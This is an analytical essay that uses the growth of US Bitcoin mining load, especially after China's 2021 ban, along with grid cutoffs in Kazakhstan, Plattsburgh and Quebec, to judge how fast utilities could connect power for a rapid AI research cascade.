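# Bitcoin mining as a precedent for rapid gigawatt-scale electricity load growth

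## Mining, grid connections and the question about AI

Bitcoin mining companies run large numbers of specialized computers to earn newly issued bitcoin. Between 2020 and 2024, miners in the United States went from using little electricity to drawing several gigawatts, much of it in Texas. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to speed up AI research, the time needed to obtain electricity might hold the process back, and the growth of mining is relevant to whether it would. American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), so mining is one of the few recent examples of an industry that needed gigawatts quickly. Many mining companies have since turned their sites over to AI computing, which makes the comparison more plausible.

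An AI research cascade is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do enough of the work of AI research to produce better systems, which then do the work even faster. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops through which this could happen: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots manufacture more chips. The software loop could in principle run on existing chips, which matters a good deal for the argument about power.

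No one knows how long a cascade would last, but the estimates are short. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated research to pack so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Others are less sure that anything like this is near. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The duration matters for electricity because a grid connection that arrives in year five would be too late for a cascade that lasts two years.

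### What a mine does with electricity

Bitcoin miners compete by guessing numbers. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects 3.125 new bitcoin plus fees. To win, a miner's machines combine the block's data with an arbitrary number and run the result through a fixed algorithm, which returns a string of characters called a hash. The miner wins if the hash begins with enough zeros; otherwise, the machines try another number. Guessing is the only way to find a winning number, but anyone can check one immediately, so it proves that somebody did the work. This is why the method is called "proof of work". The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains it at more length.

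Hashrate is the number of guesses per second. Every guess has the same tiny chance of winning, so a miner with 1% of the world's hashrate can expect about 1% of the world's rewards. Adding machines does not increase the total rewards, because the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle roughly every two weeks to keep blocks ten minutes apart. Miners therefore have good reason to connect their machines quickly. Machines waiting for power earn nothing, and rivals' new machines shrink the share they will earn later.

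The Congressional Research Service describes a mining machine that makes 255 trillion guesses a second on 5,304 watts, or about 21 joules per terahash (a trillion guesses). Electricity is the main running cost, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). *Cryptocurrency’s Energy Paradox*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), put the electricity needed to earn one bitcoin in January 2025 at 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, with bitcoin at $105,000. On those figures, and leaving out transaction fees, the break-even power price was about $87 per megawatt-hour, and a miner who paid more than that lost money. The break-even price rises with the price of bitcoin and the efficiency of the machine. EPRI assumed 30 joules per terahash, and a 21-joule machine would have broken even at about $125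 per megawatt-hour.

Bitcoin mines can use simple buildings. EPRI found that they typically lack backup power, power conditioning and active cooling, and rely on big fans to blow outdoor air past racks in warehouses or shipping containers. Because the machines are all alike, a crew can switch on the first containers while still installing others. EIA found that a typical site it identified had 10,000 to 20,000 machines, and the largest had as many as 100,000. AI data centers are more complex to build. Their chips sit so close together that operators often cool them with liquid, and less than half of the power goes to the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

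Mines can also move, because they don't need to be near customers and their machines can be trucked in containers. Most industries pick a site and then ask for electricity, but miners have often chosen sites for their cheap power: beside underused power plants, near hydroelectric dams, and at gas wells where drillers would otherwise have burned off waste methane.

Megawatts and megawatt-hours are often confused. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount used in one hour at that rate. EIA had figures for the maximum draw of 101 American mines, which totaled 10,275 MW. If they ran at 80% of that for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would use roughly 70 million MWh. Customers mostly pay by the megawatt-hour, but engineers have to size wires, transformers and power plants for the megawatts. A 100 MW mine that shuts down for the 100 hours of the year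 when the grid is most strained uses about 1% less energy over the year, and the utility doesn't have to supply any of its 100 MW during those hours.

### How a large customer gets power

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, applies a special process to any site that wants 75 MW or more. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the steps as of December 2025. ("Load" means both demand on a grid and the customer who places it.) ERCOT has since begun to handle requests in a group called "Batch Zero", but any large American grid operator does roughly the same work in the same order.

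Getting a grid connection starts with a request to the company that owns the local transmission lines. In San Antonio that is CPS Energy, which checks feasibility and then charges for an engineering analysis. The customer states its peak demand, the date it wants power, and the increments in which it plans to reach full load.

In the studies that follow, engineers simulate the grid with the new load on it and look for overloaded lines, unstable voltage after a fault, and trouble with short-circuit protection. They have to include other large loads nearby whose owners have already committed. This causes delays, because the engineers may have to redo a study if a neighbor commits while it is under way. Many customers ask for a gigawatt or more, so one neighbor can change the results. ERCOT's reviews are short by comparison. It has ten business days to review a preliminary report, can take twenty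 more, and has another ten for the final one.

Once the studies are approved, the customer has 180 days to sign the agreements, tell the utility to proceed, and put up the money or security for the equipment. The utility generally starts building only after that. The site needs at least a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's high voltage to a level the site can use. If existing lines cannot carry the full load, the utility must also add or rebuild lines, and the customer may receive only part of its power until each upgrade is finished.

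New power plants go through a separate connection process from customers, usually with different developers. According to Works in Progress, the median wait for these plants in 2023 was 34 months from request to agreement and 55 months overall. People often quote these figures as the wait for a grid connection, but they are weak evidence of how long customers wait.

The last step is energization, when the customer may start to draw power. ERCOT checks that its operators can see the load in their model of the grid, that the meters report correctly, and that the equipment will stay connected through a brief dip in voltage.

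New lines usually take the longest. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, gives one to three years to develop a data center and five to fifteen to plan, permit and complete new grid infrastructure. Studies can also take about a year. In June 2026 federal regulators found that the large-load rules of major grid operators appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). One of those operators, PJM, responded with a plan to review new loads and new power plants together in a single year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even under that plan, construction would come after the review.

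So the wait depends heavily on location. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, it has reached as much as seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A customer who finds a site where existing lines have spare capacity skips the slowest step.

### The argument that power would slow a cascade

Plenty of people think electricity is now the limit on AI. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* describes it as the new constraint on innovation, and Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and thinks that supplying it will be hard. Applied to a cascade, the argument needs something like these premises:

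1. A cascade would soon need more computing power, because better software on existing chips would not carry it far.
2. More computing power would take more electricity, even as chips become more efficient.
3. The electricity would have to go to new sites, because the leading AI companies could not take over enough sites that already have power.
4. Utilities and grid operators cannot connect large new loads within the months or few years that a cascade might last. **This is the premise on which mining bears.**
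5. AI companies could not fill the gap with generators of their own.

If all five hold, the wait for power slows the cascade.

Figures like five to fifteen years are for building new grid infrastructure, so they give only limited support to premise 4, which is about connecting loads, some of which need very little new infrastructure. Mining can show how often large customers connected using existing lines, and how long they waited when they did. Connecting a few hundred megawatts within a year would disprove an absolute claim that utilities cannot connect large loads that fast, but it would not show whether they could connect 50 GW at the same pace.

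The other premises are of mixed quality. Premise 1 is shakier than it looks, even on the economists' own model of a bottleneck, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out. Let C be computing power and L the labor of researchers, human or AI, each equal to 1 today, and let *a* be the weight on computing power. The pace of software progress is then

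pace = [*a*·C^ρ + (1 − *a*)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ says how easily labor can stand in for computing power. When ρ is negative, neither input gets far without the other. Hold C at 1 and let L grow without limit: the second term shrinks to nothing and the pace levels off at *a*^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights that is 0.5^(−5), or 32, close to the thirtyfold ceiling that Forethought reports. A ceiling, yes, but a very high one. At thirty times today's pace, a decade of software progress takes four months, with no new substation anywhere. The result does lean heavily on ρ. At −0.5 the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of only four.

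Premise 2 is well supported. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading AI model has roughly doubled every year despite better chips, and the research group Epoch AI expects the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

Premise 3 is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* counts about 30 GW of AI data center capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, and a company at the front of a cascade could try to buy access to capacity that others already hold. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each unit of computing. AI companies can also bid for working mines, which already have power.

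Elon Musk's company xAI has already done what premise 5 rules out at least once. According to Works in Progress, its Memphis data center could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky credits xAI with bringing a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. This does not show that a whole industry could do the same at once.

### Price, switching off and bad power

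People who compare mines with AI data centers tend to call mines "flexible" without distinguishing between willingness to pay high prices, ability to switch off, and tolerance of unreliable supply. A customer can have any of these without the others.

Miners are willing to pay less for electricity than AI companies are. A miner will not knowingly pay more than its break-even price for long. For an AI company, electricity costs little compared with chips, and CSIS finds that data center developers care far more about how soon they get power than about what it costs. American grid operators have mostly taken connection requests in order of arrival and charged little for them, so a company can't simply pay to be connected first. It can pay for other ways to get power sooner, such as rented turbines or a site that somebody else has already connected.

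Bitcoin mines are well suited to switching off. Each guess is independent of the last, so a miner who cuts the power loses only the income from those hours. AI training does build on its earlier steps, but it is more flexible than planners assume. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports experiments in which AI clusters raised and lowered their power use while continuing production work. Planners still treat data centers as firm loads, meaning the utility must guarantee them full power at all times, and size the grid for the hour when it is most strained. A customer who would reliably stay off in that hour might not have to wait for a grid upgrade. According to Ostrovsky, the US grid could accommodate another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, though he adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

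Tolerating unreliable supply means being able to withstand unplanned outages. Mines operate without backup power because an unexpected outage costs them little. A data center with batteries and generators might disconnect from the grid whenever the utility asked, so the utility would consider it flexible, even if the equipment inside could not go a second without electricity.

A customer that tolerates interruptions can still cause problems for the grid. ERCOT has found that both data centers and mines tend to drop off during ordinary dips in voltage. The mine's owner may hardly notice, but the sudden loss of hundreds of megawatts can destabilize the system for everyone else. Under ERCOT's interim rules, a load that would endanger the grid by dropping off in this way can still connect, provided it accepts temporary cuts in its power (curtailment) once the control room has the tools to impose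 them.

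## The move from China to the United States, 2021 to 2022

Miners in China had 46% of the world's hashrate in April 2021, as Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. By July their reported share was zero. The Chinese government announced a crackdown on May 21, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021). Hashrate Index's *China Banned Bitcoin Mining* reports that officials first stopped coal-powered mining in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, and that about a month later Qinghai and Sichuan ordered all miners to shut down.

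The ban works as a natural experiment. To grow, a miner needs money, machines and a site with power, and it is usually hard to tell which of these is limiting growth. In the summer of 2021, miners had huge numbers of working machines and nowhere to plug them in, so how quickly the machines came back on is evidence of how quickly people could find sites and power. The experiment is imperfect because manufacturers kept shipping new machines throughout and 2021 was an unusually profitable year for mining.

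### The recovery

Global hashrate peaked at about 180 exahashes per second (EH/s) in mid-May and fell to just below 90 by the end of June, according to The Block. An exahash is a million terahashes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a lower minimum of 57 EH/s on June 27, but daily figures are noisy because analysts infer hashrate from how many blocks miners happened to find. Nearly everyone else in this field relies on estimates from the center, a research group at the University of Cambridge.

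Hashrate was back to 194 EH/s by December 21, about six months after the bottom, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022, about eight months after the bottom. That was faster than some people in the industry expected. Perrill, the head of Compute North, a company that ran sites for other people's machines, guessed in 2021 that a new record would not come until the second or third quarter of 2022, according to The Block's *Compute North plans to add 1.2 gigawatts of bitcoin mining colocation capacity*.

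Part of the recovery took place in China itself. Some miners operated covertly, using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites, and by January 2022 China had recovered to 21% of the world's hashrate, or about 40 EH/s. Outside China, hashrate rose by roughly 60 EH/s in seven months, from under 90 EH/s at the end of June 2021 to about 148 EH/s in January. The United States accounted for about three quarters of that gain.

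### Cheap machines and expensive sites

Prices moved as one would expect if sites were scarcer than machines. A hardware broker quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Bitcoin Miners Thwarted by Data Center Crunch* said sellers were offering machines at 2020 prices. Meanwhile, the price of hosting, in which a company provides space and power for someone else's machines, rose. Chinese miners were offering six to nine cents per kilowatt-hour when five had counted as expensive, according to Coinspeaker's *Bitcoin Miners on Hunt for Hosting Space in US*. The chief strategy officer of the investment firm CoinShares said, "Machines are no longer the bottleneck." *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) found evidence that owners were keeping even next-generation machines in warehouses for lack of space.

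Moving the machines took time too. Owners had to collect them from around China, test, clean and pack them, then ship them and clear customs. An executive at Compass Mining, which arranged hosting, expected nobody to be back online in June or July, according to The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift*. BIT Mining had 50,113 machines in Xinjiang and Qinghai in May, and an early progress update listed 3,819 running in Kazakhstan, as The Block reported. Bit Digital, which had begun moving earlier, signed up for 60 MW of North American hosting and expected to finish moving in the third quarter of 2021, according to Blockworks' *Bit Digital Cashes in on Chinese Mining Exodus*.

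The events of summer 2021 are good evidence that ready-to-use mining sites were scarce, but weaker evidence that utilities caused the scarcity. A finished site needs a building, racks, transformers and wiring as well as a grid connection, and Coinspeaker mentions short supplies of building materials. Another Compass Mining executive, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, thought new facilities might need six months or more, and described a hosting shortage that predated the ban.

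### American growth, in hashes and in gigawatts

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gives American hashrate for four months in this period. Multiplying EH/s by joules per terahash gives megawatts, because an exahash is a million terahashes and a megawatt is a million watts. The last column assumes 50 joules per terahash and counts only the electricity used by the mining machines.

| Month | US hashrate (EH/s) | Share of world | Power at 50 J/TH |
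|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 15.74 | 10.55% | 0.8 GW |
| June 2021 | 26.18 | 21.81% | 1.3 GW |
| August 2021 | 42.74 | 35.40% | 2.1 GW |
| January 2022 | 70.97 | 37.84% | 3.5 GW |

On that assumption, the gain over the year was roughly 2.8 GW. The figure covers only energized load, from machines that were running, and excludes the speculative requests in connection queues.

The US share of global Bitcoin hashrate began rising before China banned mining. According to Rauchs, it rose from 4.1% in September 2019 to 16.8% in April 2021, while China's share fell from 75.5% to 46%. American hashrate grew by two thirds between January and June 2021. If Compass Mining was right that no machines displaced from China would be running by June, American miners must have achieved this growth mostly with machines they had bought for the purpose.

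The August figure of 43 EH/s for the United States is probably too high. Reported Chinese hashrate was zero in July and August, then 30 EH/s in September, and the center doubts that anyone could build that many hidden sites in a month. More likely, Chinese miners had kept running and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. If China had a fifth of the world's hashrate in August, and the disguised machines were spread evenly over other countries' totals, the American figure should be about 34 EH/s. January 2022 is a better endpoint because many Chinese miners had gone back to Chinese proxies by then.

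Neumueller estimates that the world's machines averaged 63.6 joules per terahash in 2021, more than the 50 assumed above. An earlier version of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's model gave 74.2, which he considers too high. The average had risen from about 50 in October 2020 to nearly 70 in February 2021, because mining became so profitable that old, inefficient machines were worth running again. The centre's *Methodology* for its electricity index puts the overhead for fans and other equipment at 10%. With 63.6 joules per terahash and this overhead, the load from American mining grew by 3.9 GW, from 1.1 GW to 5.0 GW.

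But this calculation uses one year's average efficiency for both January 2021 and January 2022, and the machines became more efficient between those dates. Neumueller's global estimate for 2022 is 95.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours), or 10.9 GW on average. Hashrate rose from under 190 to about 250 EH/s over that year, so the machines must have averaged about 45 joules per terahash. The 2021 average was 64, so 50 is a reasonable guess for January 2022. January 2021 was closer to 65. With those two values and the overhead, the load rose from 1.1 GW to 3.9 GW, which is again a gain of 2.8 GW.

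The gain would be smaller if most of the added machines were new. The Block's *An overview of new Bitcoin mining power capacities in the Americas* puts the newest generation at about 35 joules per terahash, which would make the gain 2.1 GW. The plausible range for the one-year gain is therefore about 2 to 4 GW, with 2.8 GW as a reasonable central estimate.

That load was spread over many utilities. At the end of 2021, Georgia had 31% of American hashrate, and Texas and Kentucky had 11% each, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Those shares of 3.9 GW come to about 1.2 GW in Georgia and 0.4 GW in Texas. Texas later became the center of American mining.

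Much of the electricity came from places with spare capacity. The EIA tracked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose output had been low, and their combined generation rose sharply in 2021 after miners set up there. Other miners took over old industrial sites, such as a closed aluminum smelter at Rockdale, Texas. This growth is therefore weak evidence of how quickly new lines and plants can be built.

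### How much American miners use

In February 2024 EIA published two estimates of mining's electricity use in the United States. The first, a top-down estimate, multiplies the Cambridge range for worldwide use in 2023, 67 to 240 TWh, by a US share of about 38%. This gives 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity demand. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 2.9 to 10.4 GW.

The range is wide because its ends rest on deliberately extreme assumptions. The low end assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine on the market, and the high end that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still makes money at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The center's best guess for 2023, which assumes a mix weighted toward newer machines, was 120 TWh worldwide. An American share of 38% would be about 46 TWh, or 5.2 GW on average.

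EIA's other method was to list individual mines using company reports, trade publications, news articles and miners' letters to Congress. It found 137 mines, and the 101 with a known maximum draw account for the 10,275 MW given earlier. At 80% utilization, those 101 would draw about 8.2 GW on average.

Capacity exceeds use because a company may build a site for more machines than it has installed, some machines are always broken, and owners switch machines off when the price of electricity rises above their break-even point. EIA says it lacked good data on this and based its 80% figure on a few mines. Deliberate shutdowns probably account for little of the gap. In a 2024 survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), miners reported cutting their use by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023. They had 7.3 GW of capacity in mid-2024, so this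 was only 1% or 2% of what they could have used in a year.

Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from timing. The top-down estimate is an average over 2023, when global hashrate doubled, while the list of mines describes the situation around January 2024. At the end of that month, the Cambridge index stood at 19 GW worldwide, and 38% of that is 7.2 GW, fairly close to the listed mines' 8.2 GW. The list leaves out 36 sites whose size EIA could not find, but it relies on what companies said their sites might use, and companies tend to overstate their size.

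A later federal estimate is lower. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) give a range of roughly 25 to 100 TWh for 2024. EPRI quotes their best estimate as about 50 TWh, or 1.2% of American electricity, which is an average load of 5.7 GW. They suspect that their estimate is conservative, and there is good reason to agree. Where the Cambridge map had no data after the ban, they assumed an American share of 34.8%. But the 49 companies in the 2024 survey had 48% of the world's hashrate, and 75.4% of their mining was in the United States. Their American mining alone was therefore about 36% of the world total, before counting any miners outside the survey. This figure could be too high if hosting companies and their customers reported the same machines. The center warns that 75.4% overstates the American share of world mining because American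 companies were more willing to answer, but that does not affect the 36%, which counts only the companies that answered.

The newest figure, which is preliminary, comes from a 2026 conference where Neumueller said that mining worldwide was using about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, up 38% in eighteen months, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. If the American share was still between 36% and 38%, American mines were drawing about 8 GW. This is the best current estimate, but not a very good one, because the share could have fallen as mining grew in places like Ethiopia, or could have been well above 38% to begin with.

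### Weaknesses in the data

Most of these numbers depend on a map that the center stopped updating after January 2022. Miners usually join pools, which combine their hashrate and split the rewards, and pools can see the internet addresses of their members. The center collected country totals from three or four pools with 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate and assumed that the rest was distributed across countries the same way.

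The sample of mining pools changed in a way that exaggerates American growth. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for the map, the sample for January 2021 contained only BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, all Chinese pools with some foreign customers. Foundry, a pool with mostly American customers, joined in February 2021, and ViaBTC dropped out for December 2021 and January 2022. So American miners were probably undercounted at the start of the period and overcounted at the end.

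This could matter a lot, because scaling a sample of about a third of the world's hashrate up to the whole multiplies every figure in it by about three. Two months after the crackdown, Foundry had between 10 and 15 EH/s, according to The Block's *How China's crackdown has shaken up the bitcoin mining pool market share*. If all its customers were American, even 10 EH/s at Foundry would have appeared as nearly 30 EH/s on the map, out of a reported American total of 43 EH/s. The scaling is fine if the unsampled pools had about the same share of American miners as the sampled ones, but nobody outside those pools knows whether they did.

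The other problem is that some miners hide their locations by connecting through distant proxies. The map gave Germany 3% of world hashrate and Ireland 2%, though the center knows of no significant mining in either country. It argues that such errors are usually modest, because a distant proxy slows a miner's connection and reduces its rewards. The exception is during a shock like the ban, which is the period of most interest here.

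In January 2024, EIA received emergency approval to collect better data through a mandatory monthly survey of miners, to run from February to July. According to the Congressional Research Service, it withdrew the survey on March 1 while negotiating with mining companies that had taken legal action. As of April 2026, it had not tried again to survey miners. It has since started voluntary pilot studies of data centers and plans to follow them with a mandatory survey. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the newest federal report on data center electricity, excludes mining.

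The basic fact still holds. EIA's list of mines doesn't use pool data, and the surveyed companies alone had about 5.5 GW of capacity in the United States in mid-2024. The timing is uncertain, because the gain during 2021 could have been well below 2.8 GW if the map's estimates were too low at the start of the year and too high at the end.

### Power, machines, money or the price of bitcoin

Sites were fairly clearly the main limit on growth in the second half of 2021. Perrill described the shortage as having shifted from machines to hosting, which implies that machines had previously been scarcer than hosting. Lack of money was not a constraint. The Block counted 28 companies expecting more than a million new machines by the end of 2022, which would need about 3.5 GW of capacity that the companies still had to find or build.

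Mining became less profitable in 2022, and Neumueller found that a large portion of existing machines no longer earned enough to cover electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Worldwide hashrate still rose by half between the end of 2021 and the end of 2022, but estimated electricity use for the year rose only 7%, from 89.0 to 95.5 TWh. Miners were largely replacing old machines with more efficient ones, so they needed much less new power than the growth in hashrate suggests. Neumueller estimates from import records that about 56 EH/s of new machines reached the United States between March 2022 and March 2023. At 35 joules per terahash, those machines would draw around 2 GW, and some of them must have gone into sites that already had power.

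Shehabi and colleagues give the price of bitcoin an even larger role. In their regression it explains about 86% of the variation in American mining's energy use, and each extra $1,000 in price goes with another 0.058 TWh a month, or about 80 MW. This doesn't show that the availability of power mattered little, because the argument is partly circular. The researchers estimated energy use from hashrate and an assumed mix of machines, and the model behind that mix keeps a machine only if it would be profitable at the day's bitcoin price. A higher price therefore raises the estimate whatever miners actually did. A regression like this also can't distinguish miners who don't want more power from those who are still waiting for it.

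In the 2024 survey of miners by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 47% rated a lack of places to deploy machines as at least a high constraint on growth. The shares were 45% for logistics problems such as late or scarce machines, 40% for access to debt and 36% for access to equity.

American miners connected the 2.8 GW in a year when sites were scarce for only part of the time, so utilities could have connected more. A richer industry that wanted power continuously might have connected faster, at least for a while. But it would also have exhausted the underused plants and spare substations sooner, which miners had been able to choose from freely.

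## Places that cut miners off or refused them

In Kazakhstan, miners used up the spare capacity in about two years. The country's share of the world's hashrate rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 8.2% in April 2021, according to Rauchs, and to 18.1% by August 2021, after China's ban, according to the Cambridge map. Part of the last increase came from the Chinese shutdown shrinking the world total, but 18.1% of the August total was still about 22 EH/s. At Neumueller's average efficiency for 2021, with overhead, those machines would draw 1.5 GW, or 1.2 GW if disguised Chinese machines inflated Kazakhstan's figure as much as other countries' figures.

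### Kazakhstan's boom and cutoff

Kazakhstan's government had wanted miners to come. In 2020 President Tokayev urged the country to attract $1.2 billion of crypto infrastructure within five years, according to *It's a mess* (2022), and miners came for the cheap electricity and the lack of regulation. The same article puts the rise in peak demand over the first three quarters of 2021 at roughly 1,500 MW, or 7%. Those figures are inconsistent, because demand that winter peaked at 15,931 MW, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's power plants generated 114.3 billion kWh of electricity in 2021*, and a 7% rise to that level is only about 1,000 MW. Either increase is large for a grid of that size. By comparison, American mining in 2023, after years of growth, was at most 2.3% of national demand.

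Kazakh electricity use normally grew by about 2% a year. In 2021 it grew by 6.1%, and by 12% in the south, according to the Prime Minister's website. The energy ministry considered mining the main reason. The extra four percentage points come to about 4.4 million MWh, or an average of 500 MW over the year. A load that started the year small and finished it above a gigawatt would average roughly that much.

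The power plants kept up with demand over the year as a whole, generating 6% more than in 2020, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Electricity generated by RES for 2021 exceeded planned indicators*. But capacity ran short in the peak hours, because old plants were breaking down more often just as miners added a load that runs day and night. The Zhambyl power plant brought back one unit in November 2021 and another in January 2022, which together added 330 MW and covered between a fifth and a third of the new peak demand. Tokayev's long-term answer was nuclear power (Fortune, 2021), but building a nuclear plant takes far longer than filling a warehouse with mining machines.

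On September 30, 2021, Kazakhstan's energy minister said that the state-run grid operator, KEGOC, should be able to cut miners' consumption first in a shortage. He argued that miners used cheap Kazakh electricity, took their profits abroad and did little for the economy (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2021). At a meeting the next day, the ministry instructed KEGOC to cut miners first. KEGOC reports withholding 83 million kilowatt-hours from miners in October, 202 million in November and 200 million in December. Those totals are average cuts of about 110, 280 and 270 MW, so by the end of the year miners were losing perhaps a fifth of their supply.

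On January 5, The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* (2022) reported that Kazakhstan's electricity needs seemed to have stabilized. But on January 21, the day of the winter peak, KEGOC wrote a memo canceling all planned supply to miners from January 24 until the end of the month, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022).

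On January 25 a blackout left millions of people without power in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which share a Soviet-era grid. The timing counts against blaming bitcoin miners, because Kazakhstan had begun cutting off their power a day earlier. A KEGOC spokeswoman confirmed the cutoff in Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*, and the head of the miners' association, quoted by Neftegaz.RU, said their supply had stopped as early as January 17. Unregistered mines may have kept running, but the immediate cause of the blackout was a technical fault.

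Registered miners also had to pay a new tax of one tenge (about 0.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour from January 1, 2022. That adds 4% to a price of five cents, so the tax can't have driven out many miners, but losing power at short notice could have. In March the energy ministry, still trying to work out who was mining, proposed licenses, consumption quotas and a moratorium on new connections. Officials cut off even mines run by relatives of powerful people, and miners gradually left, according to bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city*.

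The hashrate figures do not clearly show the exodus from Kazakhstan. The country's share had fallen to 13.2% by January 2022, but Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining electricity update* (2022) notes that a share can shrink just because growth is faster elsewhere. That happened here, since 13.2% of the January total was about 25 EH/s, slightly more than Kazakhstan had in August. The decline came later. According to the Congressional Research Service, Kazakhstan had 2.6% of reported power use in the 2024 survey of miners, which tilted toward American companies.

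Kazakhstan therefore complicates estimates of how fast grids can connect new load. Miners there got about a gigawatt energized in a year, faster relative to the size of the grid than anything American miners managed, but they had full supply for only a few months. A grid connection is supposed to deliver power even in the worst hour of the winter, and miners in Kazakhstan obtained connections much faster than anyone added plants that could supply them in that hour.

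### Plattsburgh and the neighbors' bills

The other places that turned miners away did so before they ran out of electricity. Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, has a 1950s agreement that guarantees it a set amount of cheap power from a hydroelectric dam on the St. Lawrence River. Mining pushed the city over its allotment in December 2017 and January 2018, according to The Daily Orange's *Towns in upstate New York move to regulate cryptocurrency mining* (2018). The city had to buy the extra power on the open market, and everyone's bills went up. Two mining businesses were largely responsible, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh halts cryptocurrency mining* (2018).

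On March 15, 2018, the city council voted unanimously for an 18-month moratorium on new commercial mines, with fines of up to $1,000 a day, according to American City & County's *Upstate New York city becomes first to place moratorium on new cryptocurrency*. The moratorium, Local Law P-3 of 2018, did not affect existing mines. The council could lift it early if the city found a way to protect other customers. One way was already available, as *This Upstate City Just Banned Bitcoin Mining* (Pelkey, 2018) mentions a recent ruling by state regulators that local power authorities could charge miners higher rates. When a resolution to lift the moratorium came up, councilors unanimously shelved it, according to local radio station WAMC. The original 18 months ran to September 2019.

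*When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimates how much miners add to their neighbors' electricity bills in upstate New York. It relies on changes in the price of bitcoin, because miners pick places where power is cheap and a comparison of towns with and without mines would therefore mislead. When bitcoin rises, miners use more electricity, and other customers have to buy from more expensive generators. Households in upstate New York don't influence the price of bitcoin, so the changes it causes in local electricity prices work somewhat like an experiment. The paper measures how much less electricity households and small businesses used when it cost more, and uses that to calculate what their bills would have been without mining.

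Households paid an extra $204 million a year, or $88 each, and small businesses an extra $92 million, or $168 each, according to figures Accounting Today quotes from the study by Benetton and colleagues. Local governments collected more business tax, but this offset only a small portion of the cost. The researchers also looked at China, where electricity prices are fixed and shortages lead to rationing. They found that rationing hurt wages and investment in cities that miners moved into.

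The New York estimates depend on bitcoin's price affecting local electricity only through mining. If bitcoin tends to rise when the whole economy is booming, the method could attribute some of the boom's effect to mining. The totals also aren't a net loss to society, since much of the extra money goes to power plant owners. But $88 a year is noticeable, and voters pay it while the profits mostly go to companies from elsewhere. This is a good explanation of why a city council would act long before any blackouts.

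### Quebec and British Columbia

Quebec rationed electricity for mining. In June 2018 its energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, created a separate customer class for miners and approved a deterrent rate of 15 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for existing customers who switched to mining or expanded it, according to Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining*. In April 2019 the regulator reserved 300 MW for new mining. The provincial utility had already granted 158 MW and municipal utilities 210 MW, which brought the total to 668 MW, according to Hydro-Québec's *The Régie de l'énergie hands down its decision in the blockchain file* (2019). Miners had to switch off on request for up to 300 hours a year.

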